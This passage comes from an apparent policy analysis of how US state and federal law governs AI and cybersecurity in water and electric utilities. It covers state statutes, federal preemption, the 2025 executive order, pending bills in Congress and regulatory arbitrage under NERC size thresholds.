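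Maryland has separate laws for private utilities and for community water and sewerage systems. A 2023 statute requires most companies regulated by the state's utility commission to hire an outside firm to assess their security every two years. SB 871, from 2025, concerns cybersecurity planning and assessments for the community systems. Garstka (2025), the Pentagon's director of cyber warfare, wrote to the legislative committee in favour of the bill. Military bases often depend on a nearby town's water, so the Defense Department has its own interest in that town's cybersecurity.

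Ohio used its 2025 budget act, rather than water law, to require every local government to adopt a cybersecurity programme. The requirement covers city waterworks and municipal electric systems along with police departments and libraries. Cities must report an attack to the state within seven days, compared with 24 hours in New York. They can pay a ransom only if the council formally approves it.

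| State | What it covers | Names AI? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana, 2025 | Power, water, gas and other facilities that "critical" AI controls at least partly | Yes | Nobody named |
| California, 2024 | A state analysis of generative AI's threats to infrastructure | Yes | The emergency services office does the work; utilities have no duty |
| New York, rules adopted in 2026 | Drinking water above 3,300 people; public sewage plants; most commission-regulated utilities | No | Health department; environment department; utility commission |
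| New Jersey, 2017 and 2021 | Water systems with more than 500 connections | No | Environment department and utility board, with the state cybersecurity center |
| Maryland, 2023 and 2025 | Most commission-regulated utilities; community water and sewerage systems | No | Utility commission; environment department |
| Ohio, 2025 | Every local government, including the utilities it runs | No | State auditor, through regular audits |

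Money is scarce. ECOS, the association of state environmental agencies, reports that New York is offering its water systems $2.5 million in grants. That would pay for about seven recoveries like the one in Utah. Grants for prevention should go further because many of the fixes cost little, but the grants won't pay a specialist's salary.

New York put its wastewater duties into its regulations on discharge permits, so a plant that ignores them risks the same fines as one that breaks other permit rules. This is a sensible arrangement because the department that enforces the permits already has inspectors and a procedure for penalties. It is unclear whether inspectors whose expertise is in wastewater can judge a network diagram, which was also a problem with EPA's 2023 memorandum.

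### How the laws would treat one AI pump controller

A city of 9,000 people might run its own drinking-water system and buy software that sets pump speeds and the chlorine dose. The supplier could update the model remotely.

In Montana, the city would have to write a risk policy if setting a pump speed counts as a consequential decision, but could write it after the system was running. In New York, the city would have to include the controller in its yearly vulnerability review and fix any weakness found, whether or not the software was called AI. In Ohio, the city's general cybersecurity programme would cover the controller, in as much detail as the council chose.

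Then the supplier replaces the model, and the new one doses too little chlorine on cold mornings, though nobody has hacked the system. None of the state laws in the table clearly requires the supplier to warn the city beforehand or the city to test the new version. New York does require an updated vulnerability review within 30 days of a major change to water infrastructure, but few operators would count a software update as one. The city would most likely find the problem through the ordinary chlorine monitoring that drinking-water rules already require.

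In an attack, New York's general rules would help this city more than Montana's AI law would, but neither would do much about a bad model. It would help in both states to add one sentence, which wouldn't need to mention AI, requiring notice and a test before any change to software that can operate equipment.

### Little evidence of results so far

No published study compares break-ins at utilities in states with and without these laws. It is too early for one in most places. New York's main requirements start in 2027, and nobody can count Montana's risk policies because operators don't file them. New Jersey has had its stronger rules since 2021, but no public figures show whether its water systems became harder to attack.

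The July 2026 attacks are a poor natural experiment, even though utilities reported them in some states and not others. The attackers targeted particular Rockwell controllers with shared set-ups, so a state could have avoided attack because its towns used other equipment or another contractor.

Utah's state auditors gathered information from 500 water system contacts and found room for improvement in risk assessments, training and incident planning, KSL reported. Another state body found that many systems "lack foundational protections". If Utah repeated the survey after passing a law, it would have a before-and-after comparison, which other states lack. In November 2025, attackers traced to an internet address linked to Iran made nearly 500 intrusion attempts on the state's water infrastructure in 46 minutes. The pace, about 11 attempts a minute, suggests automated software but doesn't establish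 that it used AI.

### The case for leaving it to legislatures

The main advantage of state legislation is that one statute can cover a city-owned waterworks, a private water company and an electric cooperative, whoever sets their rates. Ohio's law, for example, covers everything local governments run. Legislatures can also give new duties to agencies that already visit the plants, as New York has done with its environment department for sewage treatment.

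Legislatures can also appropriate money, and small systems need it. Barbara Van Epps, who directs New York's association of mayors, told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that financial support was key because local governments run most of the state's water systems. The Record also reported that, according to state officials, most systems supported the rules, partly because many already followed some of them. Several utilities, it reported, worried about cost and extra work for stretched staff.

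States can also move faster than the federal government when they have clear authority. New York proposed its water rules in June 2025, and their last main deadline falls 21 months later, in March 2027, compared with almost nine years for the federal standard on monitoring inside grid networks. Michaela Lee, the state's acting chief cyber officer, said New York could not wait for "stalled federal mandates".

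### The case against

Some of the states hit by the attacks have not yet acted. *Illinois bill would strengthen cybersecurity rules for water utilities* (Shea, 2026) reports that Illinois legislators were still working out a bill in late September 2026, two months after the attacks. A supplier with customers in forty states could face a strict rule in one, a policy requirement in another and no requirement in most.

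Coverage can be uneven within a state too. New York copied the federal threshold of 3,300 people for drinking water, so its smallest systems are exempt from most of the new requirements. *New York Acts To Avert Cyberattacks Against State's Drinking Water Systems* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, justifies concern about small utilities by saying that they serve the vast majority of Americans. Under the federal definition, systems at or below the threshold serve only about 7 percent of community-system customers. That makes the exemption easier to defend than the foundation's claim implies, though the same threshold leaves tens of thousands of systems nationwide to look after themselves.

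Statutes are also slow to change. Montana's legislature meets for only a few months every two years, so a faulty definition may stay in law until the next session. AI models change several times in that period. A legislature can address this by setting the goal in law and letting an agency update the details. A Texas Senate committee recommended that arrangement for water systems, in a list reprinted in the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The Promise and Peril of AI*. Systems would have to use multi-factor authentication on their control networks, and the state's technology agency could revise the requirement as the technology improved. The committee also recommended isolating control networks from the internet, which would have been the most useful rule in July 2026. These were only recommendations, and a legislature would still have to trust the agency to revise the requirements.

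Enforcement may be the hardest problem. State technology and security chiefs say they need more money, staff and training to protect water and energy systems, according to *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat* (Jones, 2026). The shortage is plausible because the same few specialists also protect the state's own networks, though the chiefs have an obvious interest in reporting one. The Trump administration's pilot in Texas gives local utilities free cybersecurity help, but only for six months from August 31, according to *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (FDD, 2026). It is due to end in early 2027, about when New York's utilities will start certifying that they comply.

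## Can federal law override state rules on AI in utilities?

Federal law can preempt even a good state rule on AI in utilities, because valid federal law prevails over state law under the Constitution. A state's freedom to regulate depends mostly on the type of utility, because Congress treated electricity, water and pipelines differently. Since December 2025 the Trump administration has also been trying to override state AI laws in general. It mainly targets rules for companies that develop AI models, but parts of the campaign could affect power companies or waterworks.

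### Three kinds of preemption

Express preemption happens when a federal statute explicitly prohibits state regulation. Federal pipeline safety law, for example, bars states from setting safety standards for interstate pipelines. A state therefore couldn't require a person to approve each pressure change that an AI system makes on a gas line from Texas to New York.

Under field preemption, federal law can override state rules without an explicit clause if courts conclude that Congress regulated a subject so thoroughly that it left the states no room. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate radiation hazards at nuclear plants, but it let California refuse to approve new plants because the state's concern was cost. By that reasoning, a state couldn't ban AI from a reactor's control room as unsafe, but its utility commission could refuse to let the owner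 charge customers for the AI.

Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state rule if a company can't obey both, or if the state rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do. For example, when the grid's frequency drops sharply, NERC standards call for automatic equipment to cut off some customers within moments. A state law requiring a person to approve every automated command would make that impossible.

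In doubtful cases, courts often presume that Congress didn't mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety. David Beier, a former domestic policy adviser to Vice President Al Gore, relies on this presumption in *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, published in The Regulatory Review. The presumption gives states limited help, because the Supreme Court said in 2016 that it doesn't apply where a statute has an express preemption clause.

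Federal regulations can also preempt state law if the agency has authority to issue them, but voluntary guidance, such as EPA's cybersecurity advice to water systems, cannot.

### What Congress left to the states

Under section 215(i) of the Federal Power Act, the savings clause for the high-voltage grid, a state may act to protect the safety, adequacy and reliability of its electric service as long as the action "is not inconsistent with any reliability standard". If NERC or an affected company thinks a state rule conflicts with a standard, it can ask FERC to decide. FERC must do so within 90 days and can suspend the rule in the meantime.

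New York has a special allowance to set rules that produce greater reliability inside the state, provided they don't reduce reliability elsewhere. The state already had stricter rules than most of the country, particularly for New York City. How much the allowance adds is unclear, because a stricter state rule usually doesn't conflict with a national minimum. The allowance would matter most where a federal standard prescribes one method and New York prefers a safer one.

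The same clause bars NERC and FERC from setting safety standards for electric facilities under section 215, so state and workplace safety rules govern repair crews' safety, even on high-voltage lines.

The Safe Drinking Water Act gives states more freedom. A state may regulate its water systems as strictly as it likes, but it can't excuse anyone from a federal requirement. New York and New Jersey have used this freedom to set cybersecurity rules for drinking water.

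Federal pipeline safety law leaves states the least room. It bans state safety standards for interstate lines, with no general exception for stricter ones. For lines within a state, a state agency certified by the Transportation Department may add stricter standards if they are compatible with the federal minimum. Courts can also apply the ban to rules that aren't labeled as safety standards. A federal appeals court applied it to two Iowa counties that had set minimum distances between a carbon dioxide pipeline and nearby buildings, because it regarded the distances as safety standards.

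Suppose a state adopts a single AI rule for all its utilities. The rule requires owners to test each new version of a model for a week before it may send commands to operational technology, and a person must then approve every command.

| System | A week of testing | Human approval of every command |
|---|---|---|
| High-voltage grid | Probably survives, since a week fits within the CIP deadlines for security patches | Fails where a NERC standard requires automatic action; may survive for slower decisions |
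| Local electricity distribution | Survives, because NERC has no standard there to conflict with | Probably survives, though it could make some equipment useless |
| Drinking water | Survives | Survives, unless it stops a system from meeting a federal requirement such as disinfection |
| Local gas | Survives if the state has certification and the rule is compatible with federal minimums | Same test, and harder to pass if it slows an emergency shutdown |
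| Interstate pipeline | Probably barred as a safety standard | Barred as a safety standard |

A state might defend the testing rule on an interstate pipeline as a security measure, since the ban refers only to safety and TSA's pipeline security powers come from a different law. That argument would be weak for a test of whether the software picks a safe pressure, though it would be reasonable for a rule about passwords.

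The boundary between federal and state authority can shift when utilities change how they do business. Anderson's (2018) *How Cybersecurity Regulation for the Smart Grid Could Upset the Current Balance* discusses a 2002 Supreme Court case about utilities that had chosen to charge retail customers separately for transmission. New York argued that it had authority over retail sales, but the Court sided with FERC because power mixes on interconnected lines, which makes transmission interstate. According to Anderson, many academics want stronger federal authority over smart-grid cybersecurity for a similar reason, while most people on both sides accept that states should keep authority over rates and equipment siting.

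Congress chose to exclude local distribution from section 215, and it could probably reverse that choice. States that want to keep control of AI in distribution control rooms have to persuade Congress to keep the exclusion, because the Constitution is unlikely to prevent a reversal.

### Can Washington make states do the inspecting?

Congress can regulate waterworks, but the rule against commandeering bars it from ordering state governments to do the regulating. The Supreme Court applied this rule in 1992 to a law that pressed states to regulate radioactive waste or take ownership of it, and in 1997 to one that made local sheriffs check the backgrounds of gun buyers. In 2018 it struck down a federal law that barred states from legalising sports betting, because the rule also bars Congress from ordering state legislatures not to pass laws.

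Congress couldn't require Minnesota's drinking-water inspectors to check whether pump controllers have passwords. It could require the waterworks themselves to set passwords and could send federal inspectors to check. This would be true even of city-owned waterworks, as long as private systems faced the same duty. Federal limits on contaminants already apply to both city and private systems.

Congress could also make cybersecurity checks a condition for states that run the federal drinking-water programme, a duty EPA tried to attach by interpretation in a 2023 memorandum. State participation is voluntary, and EPA runs the programme itself in Wyoming, which hasn't taken it on. This gives states some leverage, because if several of them handed the programme back, EPA would need hundreds of inspectors it doesn't have.

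Congress can also attach conditions to federal money, within limits. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. In 2012 it rejected a threat to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget, because no state could realistically refuse. Conditions on water money would be much closer to the highway case. Since 1996 Congress has required EPA to withhold 20 percent of a state's grant for its drinking-water loan fund if the state has no proper programme for certifying operators. Adding cybersecurity to that certification would be a modest change, but Congress would have to state the requirement clearly because states must know what they are agreeing to.

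The commandeering rule also limits how Congress can override state AI laws. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) interpret the Court as saying that Congress can't bar state laws in a field unless it also regulates the private companies there.

That protects states less than it seems to. The 2018 opinion also approved a 1978 law that stops states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services, reasoning that the law gives airlines a federal right to be free of such rules. Congress could try to give AI companies a similar right through a carefully drafted law that imposes few federal duties on them.

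### The December 2025 executive order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It doesn't itself cancel any state law, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) points out. A president can't repeal state law without authority from Congress, and Beier argues that the whole idea of using an order this way is unlawful. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instead gives federal officials several jobs:

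- The Justice Department sets up a task force whose only work is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws and makes the states that have them ineligible for some of their remaining broadband money.
- Other agencies consider whether to deny discretionary grants to states with such laws, unless a state promises not to enforce them while it has the money.
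- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state law.
- White House advisers draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order lists exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. None mentions utilities or critical infrastructure. A state-owned utility such as Santee Cooper might count as state government when it buys AI, but it is less clear that a city waterworks would. More importantly, the exceptions limit only what the advisers may propose to Congress, not the lawsuits or the grant conditions.

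The order is most likely to affect utilities through its grant conditions. If a state passed a law requiring its waterworks to test AI pump controls, and that law appeared on a federal list, the state might have to choose between enforcing it and receiving a security grant for the same waterworks. The state would have a good legal argument against any condition that an agency added without permission from Congress, but a small state might give in before a court heard the argument.

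The Justice Department was the only agency to meet its March 2026 deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favours free markets. The department set up its task force on January 9.

The department has since backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in two lawsuits over state AI laws. The first challenged a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. In May, LawSnap's legal briefing *AI Preemption* (2026) reported that a pause on that law rested on xAI's constitutional claims, and that no court had decided whether the president's order had legal force of its own. Colorado later repealed the law, though a federal proposal in July still singled it out, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The second suit concerns Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images. In August, a judge was considering whether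 to block the ban, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

Neither case involves a utility, and a utility rule would be harder to challenge. The task force's main constitutional argument is that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, even though nearly all of the pork came from elsewhere. A rule about software that runs a water plant inside the state affects people outside the state much less than the pork law does.

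The order is also directed against state laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate free speech rights. New York's inventory requires utilities to disclose their AI tools, but to a commission that has demanded records from them for decades.

### An order that asks more of the states

An earlier order, from March 2025, called for state and local governments to do more to prepare for disasters and attacks on infrastructure. It also directed the president's national security adviser to review federal infrastructure policies within 180 days, to move "beyond information sharing to action". In May 2026, about eight months after the deadline, Hinchman told Congress that no changes had been publicly proposed.

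The two orders don't legally contradict each other, since a state can protect its waterworks without passing an AI law, but they conflict in practice. The federal government wants states to take responsibility for infrastructure, and the president blamed them for the July attacks, but a state that responds by regulating AI pump controls risks a lawsuit or losing a grant. The March order also gave states no new legal powers.

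### What the bills in Congress would touch

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On March 20, 2026, the White House released a legislative framework asking Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). Two House texts followed, both from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts).

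A discussion draft in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) would stop states and cities from "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years. It would preserve laws of general application and laws about how people deploy or use AI, so it would not block most of the state measures that affect utilities. Montana's risk policy and New York's inventory concern how AI is used, and Pennsylvania's proposed cybersecurity rules apply to software in general.

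The difficulty is that the definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes an existing model, or trains it further for their own purposes. An electric company that fine-tunes a free forecasting model on its own meter readings would be a developer. "Development" includes deciding, before release, whether a model meets safety thresholds. If a state required the company to test the model before giving it to operators, the company could argue that the state was regulating development, and the state would answer that it was regulating use.

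A state could probably avoid the problem by wording its rule to cover the use of a model rather than its development. At this company, "no operator may rely on an untested model" would have the same effect as "whoever trains a model must test it." When a utility buys ready-made software, the supplier has already released the model, so the utility's own tests would come after release and the state could require them.

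The second text, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), it would block new state duties on AI developers only for transparency, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. It targets laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It preserves state rules on how AI is used, so it would have little effect on a state's rules for utilities.

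The bill could also affect utilities by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend an advanced model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable 90-day periods. A utility whose control-room assistant depended on that model might lose the assistant with little warning. A state rule requiring a fallback would be valuable then, and the bill would leave the state free to adopt one.

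The bill went to two House committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Utilities have more reason to watch the Senate draft, because a broad override could apply to state rules on AI use unless it preserved them, as the House texts do. No report of a final vote on any of these proposals had appeared by early December, a month before the current Congress ends.

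Congress has mostly handled energy security separately from AI. In June the House passed several energy infrastructure security bills, including one that would create a Senate-confirmed post for physical and cyber security (Quiñones and Cheuk, 2026, *Energy infrastructure security bills clear the House*).

### Would a broad override make sense for utilities?

Supporters argue that a company can't sensibly build one product for fifty sets of rules. According to the December order, the burden falls hardest on start-ups. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. This is a real concern in the utility business, where a small firm selling leak-detection software to towns in forty states could spend more on lawyers than on engineers. Federal agencies are also better placed to evaluate an advanced model than a state drinking-water office is.

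Opponents of preemption come from both parties. The consumer group Public Citizen complains in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) that the June draft would leave oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Beier would have the federal government lead in securing water systems and the grid through strong binding standards, but would leave electricity rates, water use and injury lawsuits to the states.

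Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at how Congress had treated earlier technologies, and found that it usually overrides states only when it puts a federal rule in their place:

- Food companies asked for national nutrition labels in the late 1980s, when many states were considering their own. Congress wrote tough rules and let states enforce them but not change them.
- Carmakers accepted national emissions limits once New York and Pennsylvania considered following California. Congress overrode the other states in 1967 and let California seek a waiver, so the industry had to live with two standards.
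- Vermont required labels on genetically modified food in 2014. Congress replaced its law with a much weaker federal standard less than a month after it took effect.

Vermont's case shows that the federal rules that replace a state's can be weak. The 1978 airline law is a partial exception to the pattern, because Congress reduced federal control of fares and routes and also barred states from regulating them, but it left federal safety regulation in place.

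Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the case for national rules is strongest for developing AI models and weaker for using them, and that differences between state laws aren't enough to justify an override. Their article predates most state measures on utilities, but its argument still holds for them. A company can write the policy Montana requires, file New York's inventory and follow Pennsylvania's proposed security programme without any conflict between them. The argument would weaken if, for example, two states demanded incompatible tests of the same pump software.

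A broad override would also affect the power grid and water systems very differently. On the high-voltage grid, the CIP standards would still apply to whatever AI they cover now. In water, EPA has no clear power to require protections, and states would lose their power to regulate AI. A city could then let software set its chlorine dose, and no regulator could require a test first.

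## Do gaps between regulators get exploited?

Companies sometimes arrange their operations to fall under a lighter rule, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage, but the public record contains few proven cases among utilities. Uneven rules would do much more damage if utilities or their suppliers could choose among them. The best evidence of arbitrage comes from security audits of the high-voltage grid. FERC staff have found generator companies following lighter rules than they should have, some through misunderstanding and some because they wanted fewer obligations.

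### Three tests

A company is engaged in regulatory arbitrage if its conduct passes three tests:

- Lighter rule: another classification would put fewer or easier requirements on the same activity.
- Choice: the company can move into that classification by changing its size, ownership, location or control arrangements.
- Motive: the company made the change for that reason.

Braham, the Minnesota city whose well hackers shut down in July 2026, serves too few people to have to give EPA a risk assessment. A city can't choose its population, so Braham isn't exploiting this gap. A company that misreads a rule may end up with a lighter burden, but it isn't exploiting a gap either, because it didn't intend to avoid the rule. And if a company's arrangement doesn't legally change its classification, the company is breaking the stricter rule, whatever it believes.

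The remedies differ too. A regulator can clear up a misunderstanding with a notice, and a legislature can close a gap by extending a rule. But a company that wants the lighter rule will look for another way around the notice.

Motive is the hardest of the three to prove because auditors can see which plants a control room runs but rarely see the discussions that led to that arrangement.

### Generators that registered late

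An audit report that FERC staff released in October 2026 describes new solar, wind and battery plants that ran above the size threshold before their owners rated the plants' computers for security. According to Ampyx Cyber, some owners hadn't registered with NERC, while others had registered but hadn't rated the new plants.

The confusion was about the commercial operation date, which NERC defines as the date after which an owner has finished testing and can start producing power for sale. Large projects often open in phases. NERC expects the owner to register once the operating phases together cross the threshold, but several owners told auditors that they planned to wait until every phase was finished. A 200 MVA solar farm that opens in four equal phases, six months apart, passes the 75 MVA threshold when the second phase opens, so an owner who waited for the fourth would register a year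 late. One company in the audits ran above the threshold for more than a year before it registered.

These cases pass the lighter-rule test because an owner that hasn't registered faces no security audits. They nearly pass the choice test because NERC relies largely on owners to come forward. In practice, an owner can choose when to register, though the law doesn't allow it.

FERC staff attributed the errors to owners misunderstanding NERC's definition or not knowing about it. This is good evidence that a plant can escape the rules for a year without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence that no owner intended it, because staff had to rely heavily on what companies told them, and an owner who had delayed on purpose would also call it a mistake. The errors all favoured the owners, but this proves little, because auditors look for companies that do too little and would be unlikely to report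 one that registered a year early.

FERC staff published advice in 2017 that a control center's total includes generators too small for federal rules to cover individually. In the 2025 audits, they still found companies leaving small generators on local lines out of the count. Ignorance is a less convincing excuse for this recurring error because the advice was already public. Staff had come across companies running more than 500 such units, with a combined capacity of over 1,700 MVA.

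FERC has guarded against this motive elsewhere. A cold-weather standard that NERC proposed in 2024 let generator owners declare that some constraint kept them from protecting equipment against freezing. FERC told NERC to remove vague terms such as "reasonable cost" and to check each declaration, so that owners couldn't use one to avoid the standard. The revised version took effect in October 2025, according to MRO. FERC was acting on anticipated abuse, so this case isn't evidence that abuse had occurred.

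### One control room for several operators

The same 2026 report described two arrangements in which one control center ran plants for several registered operators. According to Ampyx Cyber, one control center belonged to a parent company that had not registered with NERC, and the other to a shared contractor. Each operator rated its own systems low impact, but together the plants met the test for a medium-impact control center. None of the operators' procedures covered the combined total.

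The threshold is 1,500 megawatts of generating capacity in a single interconnection, a large synchronized grid such as the eastern, western or Texas grid. It is based on the highest capacity in the previous 12 months, not the power produced. NERC's *CIP-002-8*, the newest version of the standard on impact ratings, keeps this figure. The table applies it to three operators with 600 megawatts each.

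| Arrangement | What one control center runs | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Each operator has its own control center | 600 MW | Low |
| A contractor runs two of the operators' plants | 1,200 MW | Low |
| The contractor runs all three, on the same grid | 1,800 MW | Medium |
| The contractor runs all three, but one is in Texas and two are on the eastern grid | 1,200 MW and 600 MW, counted separately | Low |
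| The contractor runs two, plus 300 MW of small batteries on local lines | 1,500 MW | Medium |

The drafters derived the number from the reserves that grid operators keep ready in case a large plant fails. Those reserves can usually cover the loss if an intruder switches off 600 megawatts. An intruder in the contractor's control center could switch off 1,800 megawatts, and the three low ratings would have left that center with the weakest protections.

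The shared control rooms pass the lighter-rule test and perhaps the choice test, but FERC's findings contain no evidence of motive. There is also an ordinary reason to share, since the plants need watching day and night and one set of shifts costs much less than three.

Whether the operators broke the rule depends on how its wording is read. The criterion covers a control center that performs "the reliability tasks of the Generator Operator". Because "Operator" is singular, an operator could read that as counting only its own 600 megawatts. FERC staff count everything the control center controls, which makes much more sense given the danger, but their report isn't binding. If the staff are right, the operators were out of compliance, but if the narrow reading is right, the standard has a gap that a company could use deliberately.

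NERC's 2027 oversight plan, which lists priorities for auditors, moves "aggregation of control" into its main security category with new language, according to *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan* (Miller, 2026). The plan doesn't require auditors to examine the subject at every company.

### Splitting a control center on paper

The clearest evidence of motive came two years earlier, when FERC (2024) reported that some companies had split a single control center into several, each below 1,500 megawatts, to reduce the compliance risk of a medium rating. The supposedly separate centers shared a building and infrastructure, with only electronic access controls between them.

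This case passes the lighter-rule and motive tests but fails the choice test, because NERC's definition treats such a site as one control center. Staff added that the companies were "not fully aware" of the limits on splitting. The companies wanted the lighter rule and wrongly thought they could get it, so the best-documented case of arbitrage on the grid is a failed attempt.

A power plant's owner, by contrast, may lawfully separate the systems that control its generating units. Suppose a 2,000-megawatt plant has four units and one shared control system. If the owner divides the system so that each half runs two units, each half controls only 1,000 megawatts, which is below the 1,500-megawatt threshold, and both can take a low rating. An owner who did this to save money would pass all three tests, and the grid would be safer, because an intruder in one half could switch off only half the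 plant. The threshold therefore gives plant owners a reason to reduce the risk it measures, whereas dividing the control centers removed protections without reducing the risk.

When FERC proposed the stronger standard for the grid's low-rated computer systems, it noted that most covered systems have that rating. Once the standard takes effect, companies will have less to gain from staying in the low tier.

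### Do other thresholds change behaviour?

Energy companies respond to size thresholds when the stakes are high enough. Florida requires a state siting certificate for solar plants of 75 megawatts or more, and Florida Power & Light has built dozens of them at 74.5 megawatts each, too many to be a coincidence. In Idaho, wind developers split large projects into pieces small enough to qualify for a favourable standard price, and in 2011 the state commission cut the size limit for wind and solar from 10 average megawatts to 100 kilowatts. Neither case involved security rules, but both show how easily a developer can adjust a plant's size on paper.

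Water systems also respond to thresholds. Under the federal bacteria rule then in force, a larger system broke the limit if more than 5 percent of its monthly samples tested positive, so extra clean samples could bring it back under the limit. In *Sampling Out*, Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009) studied more than 500 Massachusetts systems from 1993 to 2003 and found that those with the most to gain from extra samples were more likely to take them. Changing the number of samples was far cheaper for those utilities than changing their pipes.

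Pollution rules for farms are a closer parallel to the grid's size rules. *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) found signs that hog producers kept their operations just below the size at which stricter federal water-pollution rules began.

No comparable study appears to exist for NERC's 100 kV and 75 MVA thresholds or for the 3,300-person threshold in drinking water. A study of the water threshold would be fairly easy, since EPA publishes the population each system reports. An unusual number of systems just below 3,300 would suggest that some were deliberately underreporting, although rounding could also explain it.

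Voltage is probably harder to manipulate than size. Under the revised rating standard that FERC (2026) approved in March, a transmission control center is rated medium if the lines it runs score more than 6,000 points. A 230 kV line scores 700, so eight total 5,600 and nine total 6,300. No owner would rebuild a line at a lower voltage just to lower its score by a few hundred points, but an owner of nine lines could get back under the threshold by handing control of one to a neighbour. Nothing in the record shows an owner doing this. NERC set the threshold after a field test of 22 companies on both sides of it, which found no harm to the grid that would justify medium ratings for their control centers.

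### Suppliers outside every utility regulator's reach

A utility can change who runs its software and where, even though it can't move its pipes to a state with easier rules. The model may run on a supplier's servers, and the staff who monitor the plant may work in another state. Regulators can hold a utility responsible for its supplier's mistakes, but they generally can't order a software company to keep an old model running or to let inspectors in.

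Other agencies have some power over suppliers. The Commerce Department can block certain technology from foreign adversaries, and the Federal Trade Commission can punish deceptive claims, but neither checks whether software picks the right chlorine dose.

Solar inverters convert a panel's output for the grid. In 2025 Reuters reported that somebody in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere the previous November, and that the incident involved a dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. No AI was involved and no large outage followed, but a company that no utility commission regulates could apparently turn off equipment in American homes.

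This gap is real, but there is little sign that utilities exploit it. On the high-voltage grid, moving a covered system to the cloud makes compliance harder to demonstrate, which gives utilities a reason not to move. Traditional rate-making also favours equipment that the company owns. Most water systems and local distribution networks face no strict AI rules that they could avoid by using hosted AI. Utilities buy hosted AI mainly because suppliers offer their best models that way.

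AI could still make the shared-control problem worse. The number of plants one control room could run used to depend on how many its staff could watch, but software that monitors and adjusts hundreds of small generators removes much of that limit. Suppose the three 600-megawatt operators each buy the same AI assistant, which only gives advice. If the supplier later switches on a feature that sends commands, its servers could control 1,800 megawatts of generation, even though none of the operators chose to combine their plants. Ampyx Cyber recommends that a utility review its impact rating when an update widens what a tool can control. FERC staff did not attribute the shared-control cases to AI, so this is a possible future risk.

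NERC's definition of a control center may also fit automation badly. The version that FERC staff quoted in 2024 describes a facility "hosting operating personnel", so a supplier could argue that servers running plants with nobody in the building don't qualify. An auditor would probably answer that someone somewhere supervises them. The revised definition that FERC approved in March 2026 covers a transmission owner that can control equipment at two or more sites. That wording is useful because it depends on what a company can do, whatever its contracts say, but it doesn't cover software suppliers.

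Labels may be even easier to exploit. Several rules and proposals treat AI that controls equipment more strictly than AI that gives advice. A supplier could add an "approve" button that a tired operator presses 200 times a night, then describe the product as advisory. This would pass the choice test at almost no cost. No public case shows a supplier doing this to avoid a rule, perhaps because few such rules exist yet.

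### Do states race to the bottom?

Arbitrage by companies can also put pressure on governments. In a "race to the bottom", a state weakens its rules to attract business, its neighbours follow, and all of them end up with weaker rules than their residents want. Most of the research on this is about pollution control, because American states have run many federal environmental programmes with some freedom over how strict to be.

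Theory doesn't settle the question. Revesz (1992), in *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition*, argued that states compete much as sellers do, and that a state accepting more pollution in return for jobs may be making a trade its residents prefer. The argument is weaker where the harm crosses a border or where residents can't see it, as in a waterworks' control network.

A race to the bottom can happen only if companies respond to differences in rules, and they do. Greenstone (2002), in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Industrial Activity*, compared counties that failed federal air-quality standards, and so faced stricter rules, with counties that met them. Between 1972 and 1987, the failing counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs probably moved to the other counties, so the national loss would be smaller.

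Governments must then respond by weakening their rules, and here the results are mixed:

- List and Gerking (2000), in *Regulatory Federalism and Environmental Protection in the United States*, treated President Reagan's transfer of responsibility to the states as a natural experiment. State data on emissions and pollution-control spending showed no general decline in environmental quality.
- Millimet (2003), in *Assessing the Empirical Impact of Environmental Federalism*, studied the same change and found a race to the top in industry's pollution-control spending from the mid-1980s.
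- Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Strategic Interaction and the Determination of Environmental Policy across U.S. States*, found that states followed neighbours that were already strict and mostly ignored lax ones.
- Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, examined how states enforced surface-mining rules. States responded to competitors when their own enforcement was the stricter, which fits a race to the bottom.
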